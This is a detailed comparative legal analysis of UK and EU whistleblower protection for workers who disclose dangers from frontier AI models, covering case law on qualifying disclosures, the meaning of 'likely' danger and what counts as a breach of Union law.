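# UK and EU whistleblower law compared for disclosures of AI dangers

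## The two laws and the question that divides them

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger at work from punishment by their employer. Britain has had one since 1999, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (PIDA), which added Part IVA to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937 (the Directive), in 2019. It requires every member state to pass its own law meeting a common minimum standard.

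Both laws can protect a worker who reports a food factory for breaking hygiene rules. They differ when a danger involves no breach of the law. PIDA protects a worker who discloses that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody is acting unlawfully. The Directive protects a person who reports a breach of Union law, and since 2 August 2026 that has included breaches of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

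This gap could matter a good deal for AI. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive for people who work in AI, point out that regulation struggles to keep up with the technology and that insiders can see problems outsiders cannot. An insider may well notice a danger before any law forbids it.

### Four questions

Both laws work after the fact. A worker who speaks up and then loses a job or a promotion, or suffers some other disadvantage (British law calls any of these a detriment), can bring a claim, which in Britain goes to an employment tribunal. The outcome depends on four questions: whether the law covers the information, whether the worker gave it to a recipient the law allows, whether the report caused the bad treatment, and what remedy follows.

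Each law uses a list to define which kinds of information it covers. PIDA lists wrongs and dangers, including crimes, breaches of any legal obligation, damage to the environment and danger to health or safety. A disclosure of information about one of these is a "qualifying disclosure". The Directive mainly lists areas of EU law, such as product safety, transport safety and data protection, and the information must concern a breach in one of them.

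In Britain, a qualifying disclosure becomes a "protected disclosure" only if the worker makes it to the right person. The simplest route is to tell the employer. A worker may instead tell a prescribed person, which is a body or office-holder that UK regulations name to receive disclosures on stated subjects. The worker must then reasonably believe that the matter falls within that person's remit and that the allegation is substantially true. Disclosures to the press must meet further conditions. The Directive lets people report straight to a public authority. It protects going public only in some situations, such as when nobody took proper action on an earlier report or when the breach may be an imminent danger to the public.

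A worker who makes a disclosure about the wrong subject or to the wrong recipient can lose protection under PIDA. The disclosure may then also breach the worker's duty of confidence to the employer, as the House of Commons Library noted in *Whistleblowing and gagging clauses* (2023). No one can be certain beforehand whether a complaint qualifies, because only a tribunal can determine that, according to the British government's guidance for prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing* (April 2026). Both laws consider what the worker reasonably believed at the time, so a worker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts can still be protected.

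Causation is hard to prove because employers remain free to dismiss, demote or reorganise for reasons unrelated to a report. The Directive's preamble notes that a retaliating employer is likely to give some other reason, and may well have better documentation to support it. If an engineer reports a danger in March and loses her job in a round of redundancies in June, the outcome of her claim depends heavily on which side has to prove why she was dismissed.

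If the whistleblower wins, the remedy may be money or her old job back. The preamble lists losses a court might compensate, including lost wages, future income, legal and medical costs, and pain and suffering. The legislators also worried that large organisations might routinely pay workers instead of taking them back, which could deter future whistleblowers.

A tribunal that finds for the worker makes orders about the worker's job and money, but the unsafe product remains a danger unless somebody else acts. Protect, the charity that helped to draft PIDA, regards every case a whistleblower wins as a sign of failure, because somebody had to suffer for speaking up before they could bring it.

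### The disasters behind PIDA

In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. *UK submission to TI whistleblower protection project*, by Public Concern at Work (now Protect), says staff had raised concerns on five earlier occasions without effect. The fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash followed in 1988, and the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991. Public inquiries into these events kept finding that people on the spot had known of the risk or the wrongdoing, but had either been afraid to speak or had spoken without result.

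A law against retaliation helps much more when workers stay silent out of fear than when employers ignore their warnings. For example, protecting a deckhand who complains does not make the ferry company take the complaint seriously.

Protect has a stake in this history because it helped write the first draft of the law. But *Whistling in the wind*, an academic article on the Act, also attributes employees' silence before Piper Alpha and BCCI to fear of repercussions. A politician from the governing party gave much the same account in Personnel Today after the Act came into force.

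The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 began as the third of three whistleblowing bills. Protect and the Campaign for Freedom of Information drafted the first in 1995 at the request of Tony Wright MP, who introduced it under the ten-minute rule, a procedure that gives an MP a short speech and seldom produces a law. Don Touhig MP introduced a revised version the following year. It won unanimous support at second reading, but the government saw no need for legislation and the bill never left the Commons. Tony Blair had by then promised to legislate if Labour won power, and after the 1997 election his government backed a third bill, from Richard Shepherd MP. It became law on 2 July 1998 and came into force exactly a year later.

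The scheme covered danger as well as wrongdoing. When Lord Borrie introduced the bill in the House of Lords on 11 May 1998, in a speech reproduced in Brightmine's *The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, he listed "a danger to health, safety, or the environment" alongside fraud, price-fixing and child abuse. The history helps explain why. According to Protect, the disaster inquiries had concentrated on whether the existing laws and regulatory controls were adequate. If the rules themselves may be inadequate, a statute that protects only reports of rule-breaking will leave some of the most important warnings unprotected.

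### Why the Directive is about breaches

Before the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, protection varied across member states. Ireland, with its Protected Disclosures Act 2014, was one of only ten that already had comprehensive whistleblowing laws, according to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2021). The European Commission proposed the directive on 23 April 2018, according to Mondaq's *The Whistleblowing Directive*. Negotiators settled the last political disputes on 11 March 2019, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted the text on 23 October.

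Member states then had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the directive, which means passing national law to carry it out. They had two more years to make companies with 50 to 249 workers set up internal reporting channels. Because a directive instructs governments and lets them choose the wording of their laws, a worker in Dublin claims under the Irish statute. Every member state had passed a law by July 2025, although Koivula and Koch note that the Commission had found several of those laws inadequate in 2024.

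The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty, and each law it passes must rest on particular treaty articles. The Directive's opening lines cite twelve, on matters such as transport, the internal market, public health, consumer protection, the environment and fraud against the EU budget. None of them gives a general power over whistleblowing, so the legislators built the protection sector by sector. They argued in the preamble that enforcement in each sector needed help from insiders, and they attached an annex of the EU laws concerned. The Council of the European Union (2019) described that annex as exhaustive.

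The EU's limited powers explain why the breach must be of Union law, but they do less to explain why the Directive requires a breach at all. Its purpose in Article 1, to "enhance the enforcement of Union law and policies in specific areas", better explains that requirement. The legislators saw whistleblowers as a source of evidence for investigators and prosecutors, who have nothing to enforce when a danger breaks no rule. The preamble begins with people who are the first to know about "threats or harm to the public interest", but its next sentence refers only to their reporting of breaches.

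The Directive's narrow scope was also partly a political choice. The EU has treaty powers over workers' health and safety and could have included that field, but the March 2019 compromise left it out, with a promise that the Commission would look at it again. National parliaments do not need treaty powers to legislate, and Article 2 of the Directive lets them protect more than it requires.

### Britain outside the Directive

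The UK was still a member state when the EU adopted the Directive, but it never had to transpose it. EU law stopped binding the UK at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, the cut-off recorded in the UK's official copy of the Directive. The transposition deadline fell almost a year later. Before the UK left, a business minister told Parliament, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the exit terms did not require transposition and that the UK would decide for itself which rights to add. The government has also confirmed that it does not propose to adopt the Directive, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

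The one remaining tie is the trade agreement that followed Brexit. Freshfields' *The EU Whistleblowing Directive and Brexit* explains that each side committed not to weaken its existing labour protections in a way that affects trade or investment between them. That may limit cuts to PIDA, but it does not require Britain to match any protections the EU adds.

PIDA's rules apply in England, Scotland and Wales. Employment law is devolved in Northern Ireland, which has its own parallel measure, the Public Interest Disclosure (Northern Ireland) Order 1998. A worker in Belfast therefore has to check the Order instead of the 1996 Act, and the British government warns in its guidance that the law there is different.

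The British rules may soon change. In February 2026, Kate Dearden, a business minister, conceded that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as it should" (answer on Parallel Parliament, *Disclosure of Information*, 2026). On 12 October, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade opened a consultation, *Whistleblowing* (2026), on how the framework works and on options for reform. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027.

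### A danger that no rule forbids

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests these models but has no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Suppose a frontier developer has trained a new model. Two engineers on its safety team test it and conclude that it could give a stranger real help in making a biological weapon, and that the filters meant to prevent this are weak. They write a memo, which their managers read and disagree with, and the managers release the model anyway. In another version of the case, the managers don't release the model but use it inside the company, which is known as internal deployment. Suppose also that no rule forbids either choice. Each engineer reports the danger to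 a public body, and within a month both have lost their jobs.

One engineer works in London and the other in an EU country whose law goes no further than the Directive requires. Their situations are otherwise identical, including the memo. The London engineer must have reasonably believed that the information tended to show a likely danger to somebody's health or safety. She may have trouble meeting the "likely" requirement, because the harm lies in the future and depends on what a stranger chooses to do. Her colleague must point to a breach, and there is none in this example.

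That assumption is the easiest part of the argument to dispute. The AI Act places duties on developers, and a developer whose model merely looks dangerous may turn out to have breached one of them. Koivula and Koch give an example of a violation that an employee could safely report: inadequate cybersecurity for a high-risk general-purpose model. They think it is unclear whether risks that arise only from internal deployment would qualify.

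Comparing the two laws on a case like this starts with what counts as a likely danger under section 43B of the 1996 Act and what counts as a breach under the Directive. Next comes the AI Act, because each of its duties can make a danger count as a breach, and then the member states that give more protection than the Directive requires. A worker whose information qualifies can still lose by sending it to the wrong body, falling outside the group of people the law protects, failing to establish why the employer acted, or disclosing a state secret. Applying each law to five frontier AI cases can then show which of these obstacles decides the outcome.

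## The UK test: information that health or safety is likely to be endangered

Whether British law protects the London engineer depends first on section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which defines a qualifying disclosure. Tribunals split the definition into five requirements, and the worker must prove all of them. She must have disclosed information. She must have believed that the disclosure was in the public interest and that the information "tends to show" one of the listed wrongs or dangers, and both beliefs must have been reasonable. Mr Justice Linden called these requirements "evidentially exacting" in *Twist DX Ltd and Others v Dr Niall Armes* (2020), a decision of the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals on points of law.

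### Information and allegations

In 2009 Karen Kilraine, who worked on school standards for the London Borough of Wandsworth, wrote to a manager about "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me". An employment tribunal held that her letter could not qualify, because it made allegations and disclosed no information. The tribunal took this distinction from an earlier appeal ruling, Cavendish Munro v Geduld. In that ruling's example, a hospital worker who says "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" gives information, while one who says "you are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" only makes an allegation.

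In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a statement can be both information and an allegation. Lord Justice Sales said it must have "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of tending to show one of the listed matters. Kilraine lost because neither of her disclosures met the test. The first complained of "inappropriate" behaviour, which could mean almost anything. The second, a later email, described how her line manager had responded when she raised a concern about child safeguarding. It contained enough facts, but they did not suggest that the council had broken any legal duty.

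Context can supply facts that the words leave out. Sales imagined a worker who takes a manager to a ward, points at the needles lying around and says that the hospital is breaking safety requirements. The words and the needles together qualify. An engineer who says "we can't release this" while she and her manager look at the test results is in a similar position. It doesn't matter that the manager has already read the results, because under section 43L, in the Act's *Part IVA Protected disclosures*, drawing someone's attention to information they already have counts as disclosing it.

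A forecast can also be information. *Whistling to no avail; Protected disclosures post Kilraine v Wandsworth LBC* (2018), a critical article on the case law, describes Anastasiou, a Western Union sales employee who told an internal investigation that the company had about a 30% chance of meeting its target of 10,000 additional retail locations unless it changed its approach. The appeal tribunal agreed in 2014 that this was information because he based it on his experience and his knowledge of what was happening. A safety team's estimate of the chance of misuse seems to be much the same kind of forecast.

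The same article argues that the courts may still demand too much detail too early. It gives the example of a nurse who tells managers that a named doctor is putting patients at risk, asks for an urgent meeting and asks not to work alongside the doctor in the meantime. He holds back the details because he doesn't yet know whether the hospital will keep them confidential. If the hospital punished him before the meeting, a tribunal might find that he had said nothing specific enough to qualify.

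Something similar nearly happened to Dr Niall Armes, who ran Twist DX, a British diagnostics company in the American group Abbott. He believed that another group company's flu-testing device had a design fault that let earlier tests contaminate later ones and produce false results. He lost his job in May 2018 and based his claim on seven disclosures. The companies accepted that he had raised contamination at a conference in Maine that January, but his claim relied mostly on later emails and not on what he said there. In the first email, he told a colleague that she now had "the black swan" in her sights, by which he meant that contamination could turn into a catastrophic product event. Linden held that this email and five of the other disclosures had no reasonable prospect of qualifying, although Armes could apply to amend his case. The remaining disclosure was a long email with a white paper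 attached, which he could still rely on.

### A belief can be reasonable and wrong

The leading case on mistakes is the Court of Appeal's *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). In 2004 Mr Babula's students told him that their previous lecturer had said in front of the Muslim students that he wished for a September 11 attack on London. Babula, an American citizen, contacted the CIA and the FBI and told the college he had done so. He believed the lecturer had committed the crime of inciting racial hatred. The tribunal ruled against Babula because it thought the remarks could at worst have incited religious hatred, which was not yet an offence. It also had to follow an earlier appeal ruling, *Kraus v Penna*, under which a worker's reasonable belief in a legal duty gave no protection if the duty did not exist.

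The Court of Appeal overturned that rule. *Whistleblowing Kraus v Penna* (Barnett, 2007) reported that it is enough for the worker to reasonably believe that the offence or obligation exists. Lord Justice Wall thought it unrealistic to expect people on the factory floor to know the criminal law in detail. He also pointed out that "tends to show" is weaker than "shows".

A tribunal can therefore disagree with the worker and still find her belief reasonable. The employer's view of whether the disclosure qualifies is irrelevant, as the Court of Appeal held in a later case, Beatt v Croydon Health Services, where the employer argued that it had genuinely thought the disclosures unprotected. The London engineer's claim is no weaker if managers read her memo and sincerely reject it.

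The truth of a disclosure is still evidence of whether the worker reasonably believed it. If she claims to have seen something herself and the tribunal finds that it never happened, she will struggle to show that she reasonably believed it.

The worker's expertise also affects whether a belief is reasonable. In Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board, the appeal tribunal asked what a person in the worker's position would reasonably believe. It gave the example of a healthy young man who dies during a routine operation. A lay observer might reasonably conclude that someone had made a mistake, while a surgeon who knows the risks of the procedure might not. The surgeon's opinion deserves more respect, but he should also look at all the material, including the records, before making the disclosure.

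A tribunal should take an AI safety team member's reading of the test results seriously. But if a colleague's later tests found that the filters work, and she could have read those results but didn't, her belief looks much less reasonable. Specialists do lose on this point. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Therese Mary William v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2024), a doctor's claim failed partly because the tribunal had found that she did not reasonably believe her disclosures tended to show a danger to anyone's health or safety.

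The Korashi approach is not entirely secure. In Chesterton v Nurmohamed, a case on the public interest, the Court of Appeal said that a tribunal may find a belief reasonable for reasons that never occurred to the worker, whereas Korashi ties reasonableness much more closely to what the worker knew. In Twist DX, Linden noted this tension and saw force in both arguments, but left the point open. The answer could decide a case in which an engineer reasoned poorly but other evidence available at the time supported her conclusion.

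### The public interest

Parliament added the public interest requirement in 2013. Before then, workers could present a breach of their own employment contract as whistleblowing, and some used this to turn ordinary workplace disputes into legal claims.

The public interest requirement is fairly easy to meet. Even a complaint about the worker's own contract can meet it if features of the case make it reasonable to believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, according to Employment Cases Update's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017). The worker also no longer has to act in good faith, so an engineer who is angry about her bonus can still qualify.

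The government's guidance, *Whistleblowing*, gives four factors that a tribunal may consider: how many people the disclosure serves, what interests the wrongdoing affects and how badly, whether it was deliberate, and who the alleged wrongdoer is. The last two are hard to apply to a danger that involves no wrongdoing, but the first two should be enough for an engineer who warns that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

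### The list of grounds

The information must tend to show at least one of these:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment
- deliberate concealment of information about any of the above

Each can lie in the past, the present or the likely future. Sexual harassment joined the list on 6 April 2026, under the Employment Rights Act 2025, according to the government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*. Until then, workers could report it only where it was also a crime or a danger to health and safety, as Acas' *What someone can whistleblow about* explains. (Acas is the public body that advises on workplace disputes.)

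A worker can rely on several grounds at once, as Armes did with four, but she must hold the relevant belief for each. The law firm Thompsons describes the case of Mrs Capeling, who said that six out of ten contracts were missing and that this put the users of medical devices at risk. On appeal, she argued that the tribunal had ignored what the contracts meant under medical device regulations. The appeal failed because her claim had rested on danger and concealment, and she had produced no evidence that she genuinely believed there was a regulatory breach. An engineer who reports missing safety paperwork could face the same problem if she argues danger when her real concern was compliance, or vice versa.

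### Danger without a wrongdoer

The health or safety ground, section 43B(1)(d), covers past, present and likely future cases in which the health or safety of "any individual" is "endangered". Unlike the legal-obligation ground, it does not require a person who fails to comply with a duty, so it can cover a danger that no rule forbids. The Act calls every item on the list, including this one, a "relevant failure", but this is only a drafting label that refers back to the list.

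"Any individual" covers many people besides the worker's colleagues. Armes was worried about patients who might be misdiagnosed, and the official guidance gives the example of customers who have eaten contaminated food. Babula also pleaded this ground because he feared for people in London generally, although the court decided his appeal on the criminal offence ground. Neither the guidance's example nor Babula's case involved named potential victims, so the London engineer shouldn't have to name one either.

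### What has to be likely?

Her harder problem is the word "likely", on which the main authority is again Kraus v Penna. Penna had engaged Mr Kraus, a human resources consultant, to help a client with a redundancy programme. He warned one of the client's directors that the planned redundancies could breach employment law, according to the Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures*. The client soon decided that it no longer wanted him, citing his appearance, demeanour and lack of enthusiasm.

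The appeal tribunal held that "likely" meant "more probable than not", and that Kraus had not thought a breach that probable. At most, he had believed that a breach was possible or a risk, depending on what the client went on to do. Babula overturned the part of the Kraus decision on duties that do not exist, but the tribunal's reading of "likely" remains the natural place to start.

But Kraus was about breach of a legal obligation, which either happens or doesn't, so a tribunal can sensibly ask whether it probably will. Danger is itself a chance of harm, so a driver who overtakes on a blind bend endangers the passengers even if nobody is hurt.

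This leaves two readings of the health or safety ground. Under the first, harm itself must be more likely than not. Under the second, people must probably be exposed to a danger, but that danger can be a small chance of severe harm.

### A 2% chance of mass casualties

Suppose the London engineer's evaluation team estimates a 2% chance that, if the company releases its model, somebody will use it to cause mass casualties. The managers plan to release it on Monday. The engineer believes the estimate, includes it in her memo and objects to the release.

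If harm must be probable, she fails the test, as Kraus did. A 2% chance is far below 50%, and the weaker phrase "tends to show" doesn't help her, because she doesn't believe that the attack will probably happen.

If only the exposure must be probable, she has a good case, because the release will almost certainly go ahead and expose people to a 2% chance of a catastrophe. The tribunal must then ask whether she reasonably believed that this was a danger. Most people would say it was, since they would not board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing. Once the company has released the model, she doesn't need the word "likely", because she can say that the public's health or safety "is being" endangered.

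Speaking up earlier would make her warning more useful but weaken her legal position. Suppose she does so a month earlier, when the managers are undecided and she thinks there is a 30% chance that they will release the model. Then even the exposure is improbable, and she may fail the test on both readings.

The wording favours the second reading. The next ground on the list covers an environment likely to be "damaged". Parliament could similarly have written "harmed" or "injured" for people, but it chose "endangered". An early appeal ruling, Fincham v HM Prison Service, also supports this reading. A worker had said that she was under pressure and stress, and the appeal tribunal could not see how that could mean anything other than that her health and safety was being endangered. It did not require her to show that she would probably fall ill.

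The first reading also leads to strange outcomes, such as protecting a worker who warns of a 51% chance of a sprained wrist but not one who warns of a 49% chance of thousands of deaths. It fits badly with the purpose of the legislation, which the Court of Appeal has said includes the exposure of "potential dangers" by people likely to know about them early.

There are reasons to hesitate before counting any small risk as a danger. In Kraus, the appeal tribunal refused to treat "may occur" as equivalent to "likely" and noted that Parliament had used "likely" throughout the list. If any small risk counted, "likely" would do very little to limit the ground. Every car and medicine carries some risk, so nearly any complaint about a product could qualify.

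An employer could also point to section 100 of the same Act, which protects an employee from dismissal for telling the employer, by reasonable means, about work-related circumstances that she reasonably believes are "harmful or potentially harmful" to health or safety. A 2% chance of mass death is plainly potentially harmful. The employer could argue that Parliament chose stronger words in section 43B because it did not mean to cover merely potential harm there. In Twist DX, though, Linden thought the two provisions were unlikely to produce different outcomes on the questions before him, and neither side had argued otherwise.

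Section 100 may give the engineer a second route, which does not use the word "likely" or include a public interest test. The relevant part applies only if her workplace has no safety representative or safety committee, or if she could not reasonably have raised the matter through them. It covers only what she told her employer, so it would protect her memo but not her report to a public body.

The word "likely" does not have a fixed meaning across the Act. A dismissed whistleblower can ask for interim relief, a temporary order made before the full hearing, if her claim is likely to succeed. In that context, "likely" means nearer to certainty than to mere probability, as Employment Cases Update's *Ministry of Justice v Sarfraz* (2011) records. In the Employment Tribunal's *Mrs G Wilson v Diageo Scotland Limited*, the judge called it a "possibly unhelpful" term of art. A tribunal therefore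 need not assume that one definition fits every provision, although the stricter meaning used for interim relief makes things harder for workers.

A later case, Bolton School v Evans, suggests how an engineer might show that a danger is likely without giving a percentage. An employee broke into his school's computer system after warning that it was insecure. The school accepted that the news of the break-in was information tending to show that a breach of a legal obligation was likely. The appeal tribunal thought this plainly right, without needing an estimate of how often strangers would try the same thing. Because the school had conceded the point, the case is only modest authority. Still, a memo reporting that testers got past the model's filters and obtained usable weapons instructions resembles the evidence in Evans, and it describes a weakness that already exists. A memo that gives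 only the figure "2%" is more open to comparison with Kraus.

The engineer can't safely leave the figure out. If she knew the estimate, a tribunal will consider it when judging her belief. This is a little perverse, since a colleague who was alarmed but never tried to calculate anything would have no such number to explain.

The second reading is better because it gives "endangered" its ordinary meaning without making "likely" redundant. Kraus does not rule it out. But it needs a lower limit, and the Act does not set one. A 2% chance of mass casualties should count as a danger, and a one-in-a-billion chance should not. The tribunal must judge where the line falls between them, and an engineer can't know the answer before she speaks up.

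### Failures abroad and foreign law

Under section 43B(2), it does not matter where the failure happens or which country's law applies to it. A London engineer can warn about a danger to people in Brazil. She can also use the separate legal-obligation ground to report that her company is breaching a Californian statute or the EU's AI Act. British law can protect her report about the AI Act even though the Directive does not bind Britain.

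The flu-testing device was made in Maine, and Armes similarly relied on American food and drug legislation about misdescribed products and failures to report faults. Linden rejected his opponents' argument that his emails had to identify the law he had in mind. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show a breach, but the Act does not require her to cite the law in the disclosure or even to state that anyone has broken it.

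The whistleblower must have had some legal obligation in mind when she made the disclosure. One of Kilraine's complaints failed partly because nothing in her evidence suggested that she was thinking of a legal duty when she made it. Her barrister proposed one at the hearing, but that was too late. An engineer who believes that a release would breach the AI Act would be wise to say so in her memo, because the memo would then be good evidence of her belief.

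Under section 43B(2) and Babula, an engineer's disclosure can still qualify if she reasonably but wrongly believes that the AI Act applies to her company's model. This could help whistleblowers a good deal when legislation is new and even lawyers dispute its scope.

This ground also avoids the problem of the 2% estimate when the breach has already happened. If the AI Act requires a safety measure and the company hasn't taken it, the engineer does not have to show that a catastrophe is probable. If the breach hasn't happened yet, Kraus applies directly, and she must believe that the company will probably break the law.

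A company's own safety policy is a less certain basis for a disclosure, because a promise is not automatically a legal obligation. In Babula's case, the tribunal was willing to assume that a manager was legally obliged to follow college policies, which Babula said were part of her employment contract. A developer's safety policy might become legally binding in the same way, depending on the contract.

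Section 43B(2) only widens the range of failures that a worker can report. It does not determine whether a British public body can receive a report about foreign law.

### Disclosures that are themselves crimes

A disclosure does not qualify under section 43B if the worker commits an offence by making it. Someone who discloses classified test results, for example, could commit an offence under the Official Secrets Acts. The rest of the definition depends heavily on what the worker reasonably believed, but this exclusion does not mention reasonable belief. An engineer who honestly thinks she is free to share a secret may therefore lose protection if sharing it is in fact a crime.

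The Act excludes a disclosure if making it is an offence. Acas gives hacking into computer files as its example, which is slightly misleading because hacking is a way of getting the information, not of disclosing it. In Evans, the appeal tribunal said that the information did not stop tending to show a likely breach merely because the employee had broken into the system himself. But a hacker's whistleblowing claim will fail if the tribunal accepts the employer's argument that it dismissed him for the break-in and not for the disclosure.

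Someone who learns of a danger because a client is seeking legal advice cannot make a qualifying disclosure of information covered by legal professional privilege. A developer's in-house lawyer who reads the engineer's memo to advise the managers may therefore not be protected for passing it on, even though the engineer who wrote it can be.

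## The EU test: information about a breach of Union law

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the London engineer's colleague in the EU is protected only if he reported information about a breach that falls within the list in Article 2. Danger alone is not enough. Articles 5 and 6 determine how certain the breach must be and how wrong he can be about it and still be protected.

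### The list in Article 2

Most of the list consists of ten areas:

- public procurement
- financial services, money laundering and terrorist financing
- product safety
- transport safety
- the environment
- radiation and nuclear safety
- food safety and animal welfare
- public health
- consumer protection
- privacy, personal data and the security of networks and information systems

An annex lists particular EU laws for each area, and a breach in that area counts only if it falls within one of them, so a problem that concerns product safety only in the everyday sense doesn't qualify. Article 2 also covers breaches that affect the EU's financial interests, such as fraud against its budget, and breaches relating to the internal market, including the rules on competition, state aid and corporate tax.

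The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that if a law listed in the annex defines its own scope by listing other laws, the annex covers those laws too. If a new law replaces a listed one, the reference moves to the new law. For example, the annex still names a 2001 directive on general product safety and a 2016 directive on network security, but those references now point to the laws that replaced them.

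A law on a new subject is different because it replaces nothing on the list. The legislators added the Digital Markets Act and the regulation on crypto-assets by amending the annex. They did not add the AI Act, which is missing from the consolidated annex of 30 December 2024 and relies on its own provision instead. Some members of NEIWA, a network of European whistleblowing authorities, find the relationship between Article 2 and later EU laws unclear (NEIWA, 2026).

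A court would probably not read the words "relating to the internal market" broadly enough to make them a general way around the annex. A great many EU laws exist to help that market work, and if a breach of any of them counted, much of the annex would be pointless.

### AI problems under the older laws

Some AI problems were already on the list before August 2026, because they broke ordinary rules that also apply to companies using AI. These examples show roughly where the limits lie:

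| Area | A report that fits | A report that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | A car's AI braking system misses pedestrians in the dark, so the car fails the EU's approval rules. | A developer uses a dangerous model only inside the company and puts no product on the market. |
| Consumer protection | A company advertises safety tests that nobody carried out. | A company honestly describes a model that its engineers consider too dangerous to sell. |
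| Data protection | A developer trains a model on patients' records without a legal basis. | A model picks up dangerous biology from published research papers. |
| Network security | A cloud provider fails to report a serious break-in in which thieves copied a customer's AI model. | A company outside the scope of the network security rules stores its model carelessly. |

The test does not depend on how serious the danger is. Information about the false advertisement qualifies even if the product is harmless, but data protection law does not cover the model's dangerous biological knowledge, even if the model could help to kill many people.

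Product safety is the most disputed area. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), argued that the existing rules might already cover some AI concerns, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. They clearly do when the AI is part of a car or a toy. It is less clear whether they cover a language model that people use through a website, because the annex refers to requirements for "products placed in the Union market" and the developer may be selling only access to a service.

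AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) went further and argued that the Directive already covered the whole AI Act, because the Act is a product safety law. The European Commission disagreed. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it said protection would not automatically apply to reports of AI Act infringements until 2 August 2026, but accepted that some AI cases could qualify under the four older areas.

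The Commission has the better argument. For manufactured products, the annex refers to the laws listed in an EU regulation on market surveillance, so being similar to a listed law is not enough for a law to qualify. But the Commission's view does not bind the courts, and the dispute could still matter to someone whose employer punished them for a report made before August 2026.

### Breaches that look legal

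Article 5(1) defines a breach in two ways. The first is an unlawful act or omission that relates to the laws and areas in Article 2. It need not be a crime, since the preamble also mentions administrative and other types of breach. A company can commit one by failing to report a security incident, for example.

The second is an act or omission that "defeat[s] the object or the purpose" of the listed rules. Suppose a safety law exempted batches of fewer than 1,000 products, and a manufacturer split an order of 9,000 into ten batches of 900. The manufacturer would have followed the exemption's wording but defeated the law's purpose. Similarly, a developer might arrange its training runs to stay just below a threshold in the AI Act.

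This second definition is the EU engineer's best hope if no rule forbids the release of his company's model. He could argue that releasing a dangerous model defeats the purpose of safety laws, which is to keep people safe. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how broadly a court reads the definition.

The preamble supports a narrow reading because it says that the definition covers "abusive practices" as the EU's Court of Justice defines them. In Emsland-Stärke (2000), a German company had claimed EU export subsidies for potato products that it sent to Switzerland and immediately brought back. The Court said that abuse requires a company to have met the formal conditions of the rules without achieving their purpose, and to have intended to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially. Managers who openly release a model because they disagree with their safety team do not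 meet this test.

Several arguments support a wider reading. Article 5 does not mention abuse, advantage or intention. Ninon Colneric, a former judge of the Court, explains in Gerdemann's *Europe's New Whistleblowing Laws* (2023) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of the articles. She adds that the Court generally avoids interpretations that would make a provision less effective.

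Translation also matters, because every language version of an EU law is equally authentic. The English "defeat" is stronger than the verbs in the French and German texts, which are closer to "run counter to". Luxembourg's reporting office, OSIG, describes its national version in English as covering acts "contrary to the purpose or objective" of the law. It is easier to show that a release runs counter to a law's purpose than to show that the release defeats that purpose.

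Even so, the wider reading probably doesn't cover a danger that the legislators left unregulated. The preamble doesn't contradict Article 5, so a court can use it to interpret the article. Article 2 also uses almost the same phrase for corporate tax, to describe arrangements that exist to obtain a tax advantage. And the detailed rules about which products a company may sell reflect decisions about what to allow as well as what to forbid, so they would hardly matter if every dangerous product defeated the purpose of safety law.

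The commentators seem to assume something similar. Koivula and Koch say the second definition covers the "spirit of the law", and their example is attempts to get around its letter. Blueprint for Free Speech, a whistleblower campaign group, suggests that member states consider protecting reports about breaches of ethics codes that have no legal status. That suggestion would make little sense if the Directive already covered such reports.

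No EU court has settled the question. In *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence*, Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans review the EU court cases on the Directive. Most of the cases concern governments that transposed it late, and the few questions from national courts concern matters such as lawyers' confidentiality and the conditions for going public.

The wider reading might matter when a company complies with a rule in name only. Suppose a listed law requires a risk assessment, and managers order one but forbid the team to test the function that worries it most. A court might find this plainly unlawful. If it didn't, the engineer could argue that the managers had defeated the purpose of the assessment, and he could cite the specific rule that requires it. He would have no such rule to cite if the law never required an assessment of that kind of model.

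Human rights law offers another possible argument. A Luxembourg court convicted Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, after he passed on confidential documents about multinational companies' tax affairs. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, giving great weight to the public interest in the information. He did not have to prove that anyone had broken tax law. But as Abazi and colleagues explain, the European Court weighs the public interest against the employer's losses and other factors in each case, while the Directive sets fixed conditions. The ruling might help an engineer who exposes a danger that breaks no law, but it does not make that danger a breach of Union law under the Directive.

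### Suspicions, future breaches and cover-ups

The engineer does not need proof. Under Article 5(2), information on breaches includes "reasonable suspicions", and the preamble extends protection to people who raise reasonable concerns without positive evidence. It excludes unsubstantiated rumours, hearsay and information that is already fully public. He may have no protection if he only forwards a published paper on how to defeat his company's filters, but if he adds that the company's own tests got the same result, he is reporting something the public doesn't know.

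The breach may be in an organisation where the whistleblower works or used to work, or in another organisation that he deals with through his work. A contractor who tests a developer's model could therefore report the developer.

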